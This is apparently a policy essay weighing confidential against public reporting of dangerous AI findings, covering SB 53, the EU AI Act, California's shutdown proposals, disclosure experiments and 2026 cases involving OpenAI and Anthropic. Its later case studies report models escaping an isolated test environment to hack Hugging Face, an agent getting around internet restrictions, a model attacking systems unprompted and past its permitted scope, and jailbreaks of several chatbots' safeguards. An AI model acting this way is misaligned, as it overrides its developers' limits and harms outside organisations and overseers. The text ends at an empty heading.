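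Officials have since made the federal process harder to observe. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November, officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same unit under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the concerns this raised about the centre's independence.

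A lawsuit has made the process only slightly more transparent. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

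Publicity can prompt criticism of narrow laws, as a small example from California shows. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Senator Wiener could then say publicly that settling for a narrower law had been a mistake. There would have been no such argument if only officials had known about the breach.

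Secrecy can also hide excessive caution or favouritism. Londoño notes that outsiders will suspect political motives whether the administration blocks a model or approves it, so a developer that officials have treated unfairly may want publicity too.

None of this shows that officials have ignored a dangerous finding. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if companies were building harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know". Her complaint about secrecy is fair, but that secrecy also means critics can't show how often regulators fail to act.

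### Does reporting make developers feel entitled to proceed?

Managers at a developer that has told the government about a danger may feel that they have done their duty. If officials don't object, the managers can tell themselves that the government knew about the risk and accepted it. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the general tendency of people who have behaved well to feel freer to behave badly afterwards.

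The best-known experiment on disclosure and moral licensing is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which studied conflicts of interest where an adviser gains from giving bad advice. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, the researchers divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. The estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, and guessed its value.

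The researchers always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimators' accuracy too, and paid the rest more when the estimators guessed too high. Half of these conflicted advisers had to disclose how they were paid, in a note in large bold type beneath the suggestion they gave the estimator. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how far each one exaggerated.

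| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | 0.82 | 3.32 | 7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who saw the warning trusted the advice less, and the gap between suggestion and guess grew by about $2.50. But the suggestions had risen by $4, so the warning left estimators worse off. The rise in their errors was statistically significant, while the fall in their pay narrowly missed significance.

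The jars were an awkward choice because students tended to undervalue them, so an estimator who sensibly marked down an inflated suggestion could end up further from the true value. The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off. Cain and his co-authors then ran a second experiment with 261 people, using Pittsburgh house prices, which participants could judge better. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers' conflicts were disclosed.

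The coin-jar experiment doesn't show why advisers exaggerated. They may have felt that disclosure licensed them to, or they may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. A follow-up study supports the first explanation more directly, because participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure first.

This finding may not apply to AI developers, because the experiment differed from confidential reporting in several ways. Estimators were told about the advisers' motive, whereas a confidential report tells regulators about a danger. Regulators already know that developers want to launch. The advisers were also anonymous students whom the estimators could not punish, while a developer deals with the same agency for years. Loewenstein and colleagues mention research suggesting that disclosure may work better when people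 can penalise biased advisers, although they doubt that this is practical where bias is hard to identify.

The biggest gap is that the experiment compared disclosure with silence, not with public disclosure. A developer that publishes a flaw might feel just as entitled to launch as one that reports it privately. Moral licensing is therefore an argument against confidentiality in particular only if public criticism offsets that feeling, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment is a reason to doubt that reporting by itself makes developers more careful, but it is weak evidence on whether reports should be secret.

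A related experiment may be more relevant to the officials. Advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they stood to gain from it. Without disclosure, 52% of recipients followed this advice. When the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. They felt that refusing would imply the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when people decided in private or had time to think. Officials who depend on a developer's goodwill might feel a similar awkwardness about questioning a frank report, though a government agency won't necessarily behave like a student choosing a prize.

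### Replies to the case for publicity

Public reporting can penalize developers for testing thoroughly. They find more flaws than developers that barely look, and customers may conclude that their models are worse. Suppose half of all models have the flaw in the example and testing costs nothing. Under the public rule with the larger penalty, a developer that tests expects to pay 50, half the cost of a delay, while one that doesn't test expects to pay 15, half the liability. Under the confidential rule, both expect to pay 15. Critics don't always give developers credit for disclosing problems, either. After OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Common Dreams quoted David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, as saying, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

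This argument is a strong objection to publicity without compulsory testing, but it supports secrecy less strongly, because the careful developer in the example reports its flaw confidentially and then launches without fixing it.

Developers might also respond to publicity superficially. If a patch that costs 20 persuades customers that the flaw has gone, the developer can launch for 50 without fixing the underlying problem, and outsiders may struggle to notice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later paper on the 2005 finding, discusses "credence goods", services whose quality buyers can't judge even after they have paid. Buyers plausibly can't judge the safety of an AI model either. Independent researchers could expose some false fixes, but only if developers publish enough detail for them to check.

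Some details are too dangerous to publish. Hickok accepts that classifying the federal benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Charnock and colleagues say that descriptions of particular monitoring systems or classifiers could also reveal specific vulnerabilities, but that descriptions of how a developer aligns its models generally don't. De Mooy points out that for decades governments have published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger an export control review, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the fact that a developer found a serious problem, or to what it decided to do.

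Finally, liability might make publicity unnecessary. If expected liability in the example rose from 30 to more than 100, the developer would fix the flaw even if nobody else heard of it. But to win damages, victims would have to trace their injuries to the model, and a secret report makes it harder for them to learn what the developer knew. A company also can't pay damages beyond what it and its insurers have, which matters for disasters of the size SB 53 covers. Londoño adds that if a developer makes a false safety claim and the government approves the model anyway, it's unclear whether victims could still hold the developer liable.

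SB 53 adds little to this threat. It gives private citizens no right to sue over a developer's noncompliance, and the state Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

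## The case for adding powers to stop a launch and later publication

In both versions of the worked example, the regulator receives the confidential report and does nothing. Some people see this as the main problem with confidential reporting, and think secrecy would matter much less if reports had consequences. In May 2026, when the White House was still considering whether to examine models before release, Tech Policy Press argued that "merely reviewing a model without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight.

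A government could attach consequences to a report in two ways, together or separately. It could give a regulator stopping power, the legal authority to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. It could also require staged disclosure, which keeps a report confidential for a set period or until a set event, and then makes it public.

### What SB 53 lets California do

The California Legislature gave officials no power to delay a launch or withdraw a model, even when a developer reports a serious danger to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published framework. A developer that reports the danger truthfully and then launches does not face these penalties unless its framework rules out the launch.

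Legislators considered going slightly further. A 2025 California Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. Unlike SB 1047, the tougher bill that Newsom vetoed, the amended bill would not have required them to keep that ability. The final version of SB 53 doesn't require the disclosure.

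The state can still sue developers after harm occurs. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks its agents had carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A lawsuit like this might make developers more careful about the next launch, but it cannot stop the launch that caused the harm.

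### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

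On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission's first formal step was much milder. In late August the AI Office asked developers for information about their models' security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. A developer that sends incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if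 the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what companies say.

A European official who doubts a developer's report can ask questions, test the model, demand repairs and, as a last resort, take the model off the market. SB 53 provides for none of these steps. But restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability to customers, so they suit a dangerous release better than a model that a company uses only in-house.

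### What California officials recommended in November

Newsom returned to the idea of a "kill switch" in September 2026, two years after he vetoed one, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). His order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

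Governor Newsom announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote them in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and deployment, and take the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

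UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, describes a proposal that would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

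This power is narrower than the term "kill switch" suggests, because it would apply only where the developer "cannot or will not" contain the danger (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The flaw in the worked example might not qualify, because no catastrophe is imminent on the day the developer reports it.

Other parts of the plan would probably have more effect on ordinary launches. Companies would have to prove that they met the standards, and a court could bar a company from developing further models until it did so. Officials would also see the unredacted findings of state-licensed evaluators. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes these features and supports the plan, though he expects companies to challenge it on grounds of free speech, due process and California's authority outside its borders.

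None of these powers was law in early December. Four lawmakers had drafted bills, and Newsom was planning an executive order so that agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsom hoped legislators would meet in a special session so that the law could take effect immediately. But Wiblin says the law would take effect about three months after such a session ended, and that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028.

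| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act | California, November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Law, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Proposal |
| How officials can check a report | No express power to demand the full assessment | Requests for information and their own evaluations | Unredacted findings from licensed evaluators |
| Power to stop a model | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Emergency shutdown order, which the developer can challenge in court |

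### How often can a regulator stop a launch?

Stopping power changes the worked example because a developer that reports a flaw can no longer count on launching. With the original numbers, launching with a reported flaw costs the developer 30 and hiding the flaw costs 70. Suppose the regulator stops a share *s* of reported launches until the developer fixes the flaw, which costs 100. Reporting then costs, on average,

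30(1 − *s*) + 100*s* = 30 + 70*s*.

The developer reports as long as this is less than 70, so *s* has to stay below 4/7, or about 57%.

| Share of reported launches the regulator stops | Average cost of reporting | What the developer does | Share of flawed models fixed before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Reports | 0% |
| 25% | 47.5 | Reports | 25% |
| 50% | 65 | Reports | 50% |
| 60% | 72 | Hides the flaw | 0% |

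A regulator that stops half of these launches gets half of the flaws fixed, but one that stops 60% gets none fixed because it no longer hears about them.

The limit rises with the penalty for hiding. In the second version of the example, hiding costs 110 and reporting never costs more than 100, so the regulator could stop every launch and still receive reports. The heavier penalty delayed no launches by itself, but it makes the power to stop launches much more useful. Better detection would have the same effect, which is one reason to let officials or licensed evaluators test models themselves.

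A regulator could also make its orders less expensive to obey. If letting the developer sell the model to a few vetted customers during the repair cut the total cost of an order from 100 to 60, reporting would never cost more than 60, and the regulator could intervene every time without driving developers to hide problems. The requirement in California's plan to use the least restrictive measure might help for this reason, as well as being fairer to developers.

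The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that every developer faces the same chance of being stopped. A sensible regulator would stop the most dangerous launches, and developers would know which those were. A developer with a minor flaw would report it, expecting to launch. One with an alarming flaw would expect to lose 100 from a certain stop if it reported the flaw and 70 if it hid it, so it would hide it. The power to stop launches could therefore deter the reports that matter most, just as Prescott and Slivinski feared that publication would make weak banks hold back.

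It's hard to say whether AI developers behave this way. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, made a related complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* when the federal government intervened in launches in June 2026. He wrote that nobody knew what safety standards would satisfy officials, so officials would answer "no" every time a company asked to release a model. If a "no" is certain, *s* is 1 in the example, though Ball wasn't arguing that companies would hide dangers. Published criteria would help, because a developer could see what it had to fix and would have less reason to fear an honest report.

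OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a platform for sharing software, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This is probably not evidence of deterrence, because the incident happened before the European Commission could enforce the reporting rules, and LawAI attributes the lack of a report at least partly to uncertainty about what developers have to report.

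### How an embargo works in software

Staged disclosure puts pressure on developers without requiring officials to stop a launch. Security researchers already use a version of it when they tell a company about a flaw in its software and agree to keep the flaw private until a set date. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, normally gives a company 90 days to release a fix, and usually publishes the technical details even if the company misses the deadline. If the fix is released in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it.

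The embargo keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while the company works on it. Its fixed end date matters just as much, because the company can't gain anything by stalling. If the company could keep the flaw secret until it finished the repair, it might never finish.

Outsiders usually find software flaws and can publish them even if the company objects. But an AI developer often finds the danger itself, and under a confidential rule only officials hear about it. A law would therefore have to set the publication date in advance, or a developer could lobby officials to keep delaying publication.

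### What an AI version would publish

No reporting channel described so far works like this. SB 53's annual report is anonymised, so it can't put much pressure on any particular developer. The three recommendations in Newsom's announcement cover standards, shutdown and self-improving AI, and none sets a date for publishing confidential reports.

A staged rule for AI might require publication of a redacted report 90 days after the developer reports to the regulator, whether or not the developer has released the model. The public version would name the developer and the model, give the date of the finding, and describe the danger and the tests in general terms. It would also state whether the developer had released, restricted or delayed the model or kept using it internally, what the developer had fixed, and how the regulator had responded. In the earlier scenario, the public would learn in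 June of the March finding about biological weapons, even if the company had shelved the model.

Before publication, the regulator would remove instructions for causing harm, prompts that defeat safeguards, descriptions of particular monitoring systems, and genuine trade secrets. SB 53's rule on explaining redactions would work here too. If publication would endanger people because the flaw had not been fixed, the regulator could extend the embargo for a limited time. It should announce any extension, since an unannounced one could easily become permanent.

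The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, recently published a similar report. In spring 2026 its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each. They obtained information that would help someone bomb a building or attack the electrical grid. The report is dated 16 October but became public on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. It does not show which model gave which answers. It also leaves out the prompts and the "recipes" for the attacks, which Kevin Walsh of GAO said was for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

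Redaction still allowed a useful argument about the results. Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the models, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where some details of the plans had come from. But customers couldn't tell which model had given the worst answers, so the report put little pressure on any one company. The comparison with staged disclosure is also imperfect, because GAO ran the tests itself and didn't depend on developers to come forward. Neither outlet suggests that the delay was meant to give companies time for repairs.

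### What later publication changes in the worked example

This example uses the original penalty, under which hiding costs 70. It assumes that the developer can repair the flaw after launch for 25, and that later publication of an unrepaired danger costs it 45. That is half the cost of immediate publication, because we assume old news loses the company fewer sales. The developer still expects to pay 30 in liability, since the flaw might hurt someone before the repair.

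| What the developer does | Cost if the report stays secret | Cost if the report becomes public later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw, launches and never repairs it | 30 | 30 + 45 = 75 |
| Reports the flaw, launches and then repairs it | 30 + 25 = 55 | 30 + 25 = 55 |
| Reports the flaw, delays and fixes it first | 100 | 100 |
| Hides the flaw and launches | 70 | 70 |

The developer reports the flaw whether the report stays secret or is published later, but it repairs the flaw only if the report will be published. Immediate publication led it to hide the flaw, whereas an embargo gives it time to make a cheaper repair. Even if publication of an unrepaired flaw cost the developer 90, it would still report, because it could avoid that loss by spending 25 on the repair.

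The result depends on how people treat a flaw the developer has already repaired. The table assumes that the developer loses nothing by publishing it. If the developer lost more than 15, the total would pass 70 and the developer would hide the flaw. Customers and journalists therefore have to be much more forgiving of repaired flaws than of neglected ones, which may be difficult if they can't judge whether the repair works.

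Combining the two proposals reduces how far each can be used. If the regulator stops a share *s* of reported launches and the developer repairs the rest afterwards, reporting costs the developer 55 + 45*s*. This is below 70 only if *s* is under 1/3, compared with 4/7 for stopping power alone. With the larger penalty for hiding, there is again no limit, because reporting can cost at most 100. A government that wants both powers would be wise to strengthen detection or penalties first.

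### Regulators who lack expertise or independence

The example also assumes that the regulator stops launches for good reasons. A regulator that doesn't understand the reports might delay safe models and let dangerous ones through, and one that is too close to the industry might rarely stop anything.

Both problems are realistic. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before European enforcement began. The American testing centre, whose independence critics already doubted, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), though some people argue that closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence. Wiblin concedes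 that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every California developer in depth.

Governments can partly make up for this with outside help. The AI Office and national authorities have a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Advisers can interpret a difficult test result, but they can't make a reluctant official act on it.

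Court review, which California's plan includes, mainly corrects unfair decisions to stop a launch, because a developer that thinks a decision was unfair can sue. If officials wrongly let a dangerous model through, the developer has no reason to sue, and the people at risk don't know that there was a report. Staged disclosure would help here if the published version included the regulator's decision. An official who knew that outsiders would read the file in three months would find it harder to ignore an alarming report or do a favour for a friendly company.

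### Dangers that nobody can repair after release

A repair that costs 25 after launch is plausible if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it for everyone at once. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep using the copies they downloaded, even after a recall. California's November report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A later repair also can't take back weapon instructions that a user has already received.

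In these cases the developer can't launch first and repair afterwards, which is the option with the smallest loss in the table under later publication. It would compare a loss of 70 from hiding the danger with a loss of 75 from reporting it and leaving it unrepaired, so it would hide it. Staged disclosure could then be worse than confidentiality without later publication, which would at least have produced a report.

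The power to stop a launch suits these dangers better, but only if officials can use it before release. The Commission could do that because it has the power to evaluate unreleased models. California's proposed emergency order might come too late, because officials would need evidence that a catastrophe is imminent and that the developer has failed to contain it. The state would have to rely mostly on its proposed safety standards instead. These could, for example, require a developer, before publishing a model's weights, to show that the model can't give serious help with a biological weapon.

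## What developers did after telling governments privately

The worked examples show how a private report might change a launch, but their costs are invented. Several decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic between June and September 2026 offer a partial test. The most likely case of a confidential disclosure changing a deployment is GPT-5.6, whose launch OpenAI limited after privately briefing the White House. In the other cases, the government acted on information from someone else, or the developer also told the public.

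### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol. OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Before the launch, the company briefed the White House on what the models could do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed them with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve Sol before a wide release. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners.

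Business Standard, citing Axios reporting, said the officials' reason was "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the general public in April because the model could find unknown flaws in computer systems. Techopedia describes stronger pressure and says Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval.

On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI staff about the US government's request to slow the release of the company's next model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quoted him as saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The public learned of the request from press reports shortly before the launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that on 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 unnamed organisations that the government had approved.

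OpenAI complied but objected. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company said it had agreed because doing so seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman's complaint was narrower: he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral.

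The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Officials disputed that they had given permission. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This fits the wording of the June executive order, which does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks before the limited launch. OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same treatment. Quartz (2026) noted that a government-chosen customer list went beyond the voluntary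 reviews in the order.

The private briefing probably changed the launch. If Politico is right about the original plan, many more people would otherwise have had access on 26 June. There is some doubt, because OpenAI also gave a safety reason for a "phased release" in its announcement, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The company may have been more willing to wait than Altman's complaints suggest, or it may have been making the best of a request it could not easily refuse. Officials could also have guessed much of what Sol could do from Mythos, which was already a few months old.

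Nobody has published what OpenAI told officials. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it previewed its "plans and the models' capabilities". On launch day, it told the public that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but had not assembled a complete attack by itself. If officials heard only this, early reporting mattered because it gave them a little time to intervene before the public knew, but secrecy may have contributed nothing.

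It's also unclear whether the delay made the models safer. Axios mentioned testing and meetings before the wide release, but no repair.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the government intervened after the release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable for the public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos users. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. American officials therefore had a chance to study these safeguards privately, and Anthropic went ahead with the release.

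On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all customers, saying it could not otherwise be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models in its summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

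The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Outsiders can't compare the company's account with the officials' evidence, which was given only verbally.

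Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic retrained a safety classifier. Techopedia reported that CAISI found the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. Mythos 5 was still restricted when GPT-5.6 went on general release.

This case shows much more about legal power than about confidential reporting by developers, because the finding that prompted the order apparently came from outside Anthropic and officials could enforce their decision. Unlike the GPT-5.6 case, it also included a known repair between the restriction and the product's return. But the intervention was far more disruptive: OpenAI waited 13 days to sell a new product, while Anthropic withdrew one that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

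Anthropic had involved officials early, but that did not prevent the order. A developer might still conclude that it should involve officials early and agree to a limited launch. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order had not followed such a process.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face breach

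In mid-July, days after GPT-5.6's public release, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests and meant to keep them inside an isolated test environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Sol and two unreleased models took part, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

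In this case, the public learned of the attack itself first, when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outside AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. On 21 July, OpenAI published an account admitting that its models were responsible. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. A spokesperson said the company had been transparent with law enforcement and other authorities about its findings.

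Officials may therefore have known about OpenAI's role before the public did, but probably by no more than a few days. The content of those conversations is unknown. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July.

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it better isolated its systems and expanded its monitoring. It paused for longer some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. One of these restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack.

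OpenAI does not attribute the pause to any official demand. It had a strong practical reason to stop, since it had failed for a week to notice what its agents had done. A careful company might well have paused even if it had told nobody, though the bad publicity presumably made a pause easier to justify to staff and investors.

The pause also affected training more than deployment. Sol was already on sale, and OpenAI did not mention withdrawing it. The company said it believed, based on retrospective tests, that its normal customer safeguards would have prevented the attack. If it was right, leaving Sol available was defensible, but outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement.

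A smaller incident led to a broader pause. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The Hugging Face breach took a week to discover. OpenAI disclosed the chatbot incident on 25 September and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

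Around this time, OpenAI privately told some government bodies that its models might have harmed their websites. They were among dozens of organisations the company was notifying. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. OpenAI was warning them as owners of affected websites, which is different from asking a regulator to judge whether a model is safe to use. It isn't clear which of them heard before the pause.

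OpenAI also revised its explanation of the July attack. It first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but by late September it had concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Any official who relied on what the company said in July would presumably have heard the earlier explanation, even if OpenAI had been frank.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. Roughly, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

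The next day, OpenAI published the conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would work with government agencies on testing the model.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By that account, OpenAI had already decided on the delay when it told officials. Officials might have influenced the decision earlier, since the tests had been running for several days, but nothing in the statement suggests that they did. The statement also doesn't establish whether officials heard before the public.

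OpenAI's own rules are a better explanation. Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI had published the framework, so once it announced the test results, outsiders could check whether it was following it. SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework may have added a legal reason to comply. The Hugging Face breach was also a factor. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security.

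On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks. It planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

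OpenAI still told officials about Astra six weeks after they had restricted GPT-5.6. This is weak evidence that restricting one launch need not lead a developer to hide the next danger, because OpenAI had already chosen to delay Astra and had little to lose by telling the government.

Britain's AISI, a government body, also tested Astra before its public release. Without being asked, Astra completed supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes carried on after reasoning that an action was outside its permitted scope.

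OpenAI's published tests had suggested the opposite. On 1 September it called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. The two organisations' findings could both be correct, since they used different tasks. Both tested without the normal safeguards, and AISI warned that some of Astra's behaviour might reflect an awareness that it was in a simulation.

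AISI's figures became public only after the launch. It isn't clear when the institute finished its tests, when OpenAI saw the results, or whether the company changed anything in response. If the government and OpenAI both had the figures before the launch, customers were deciding whether to trust Astra without them. That would fit the critics' worry about secrecy better than anything else in these cases.

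### GPT-6.1 Astra

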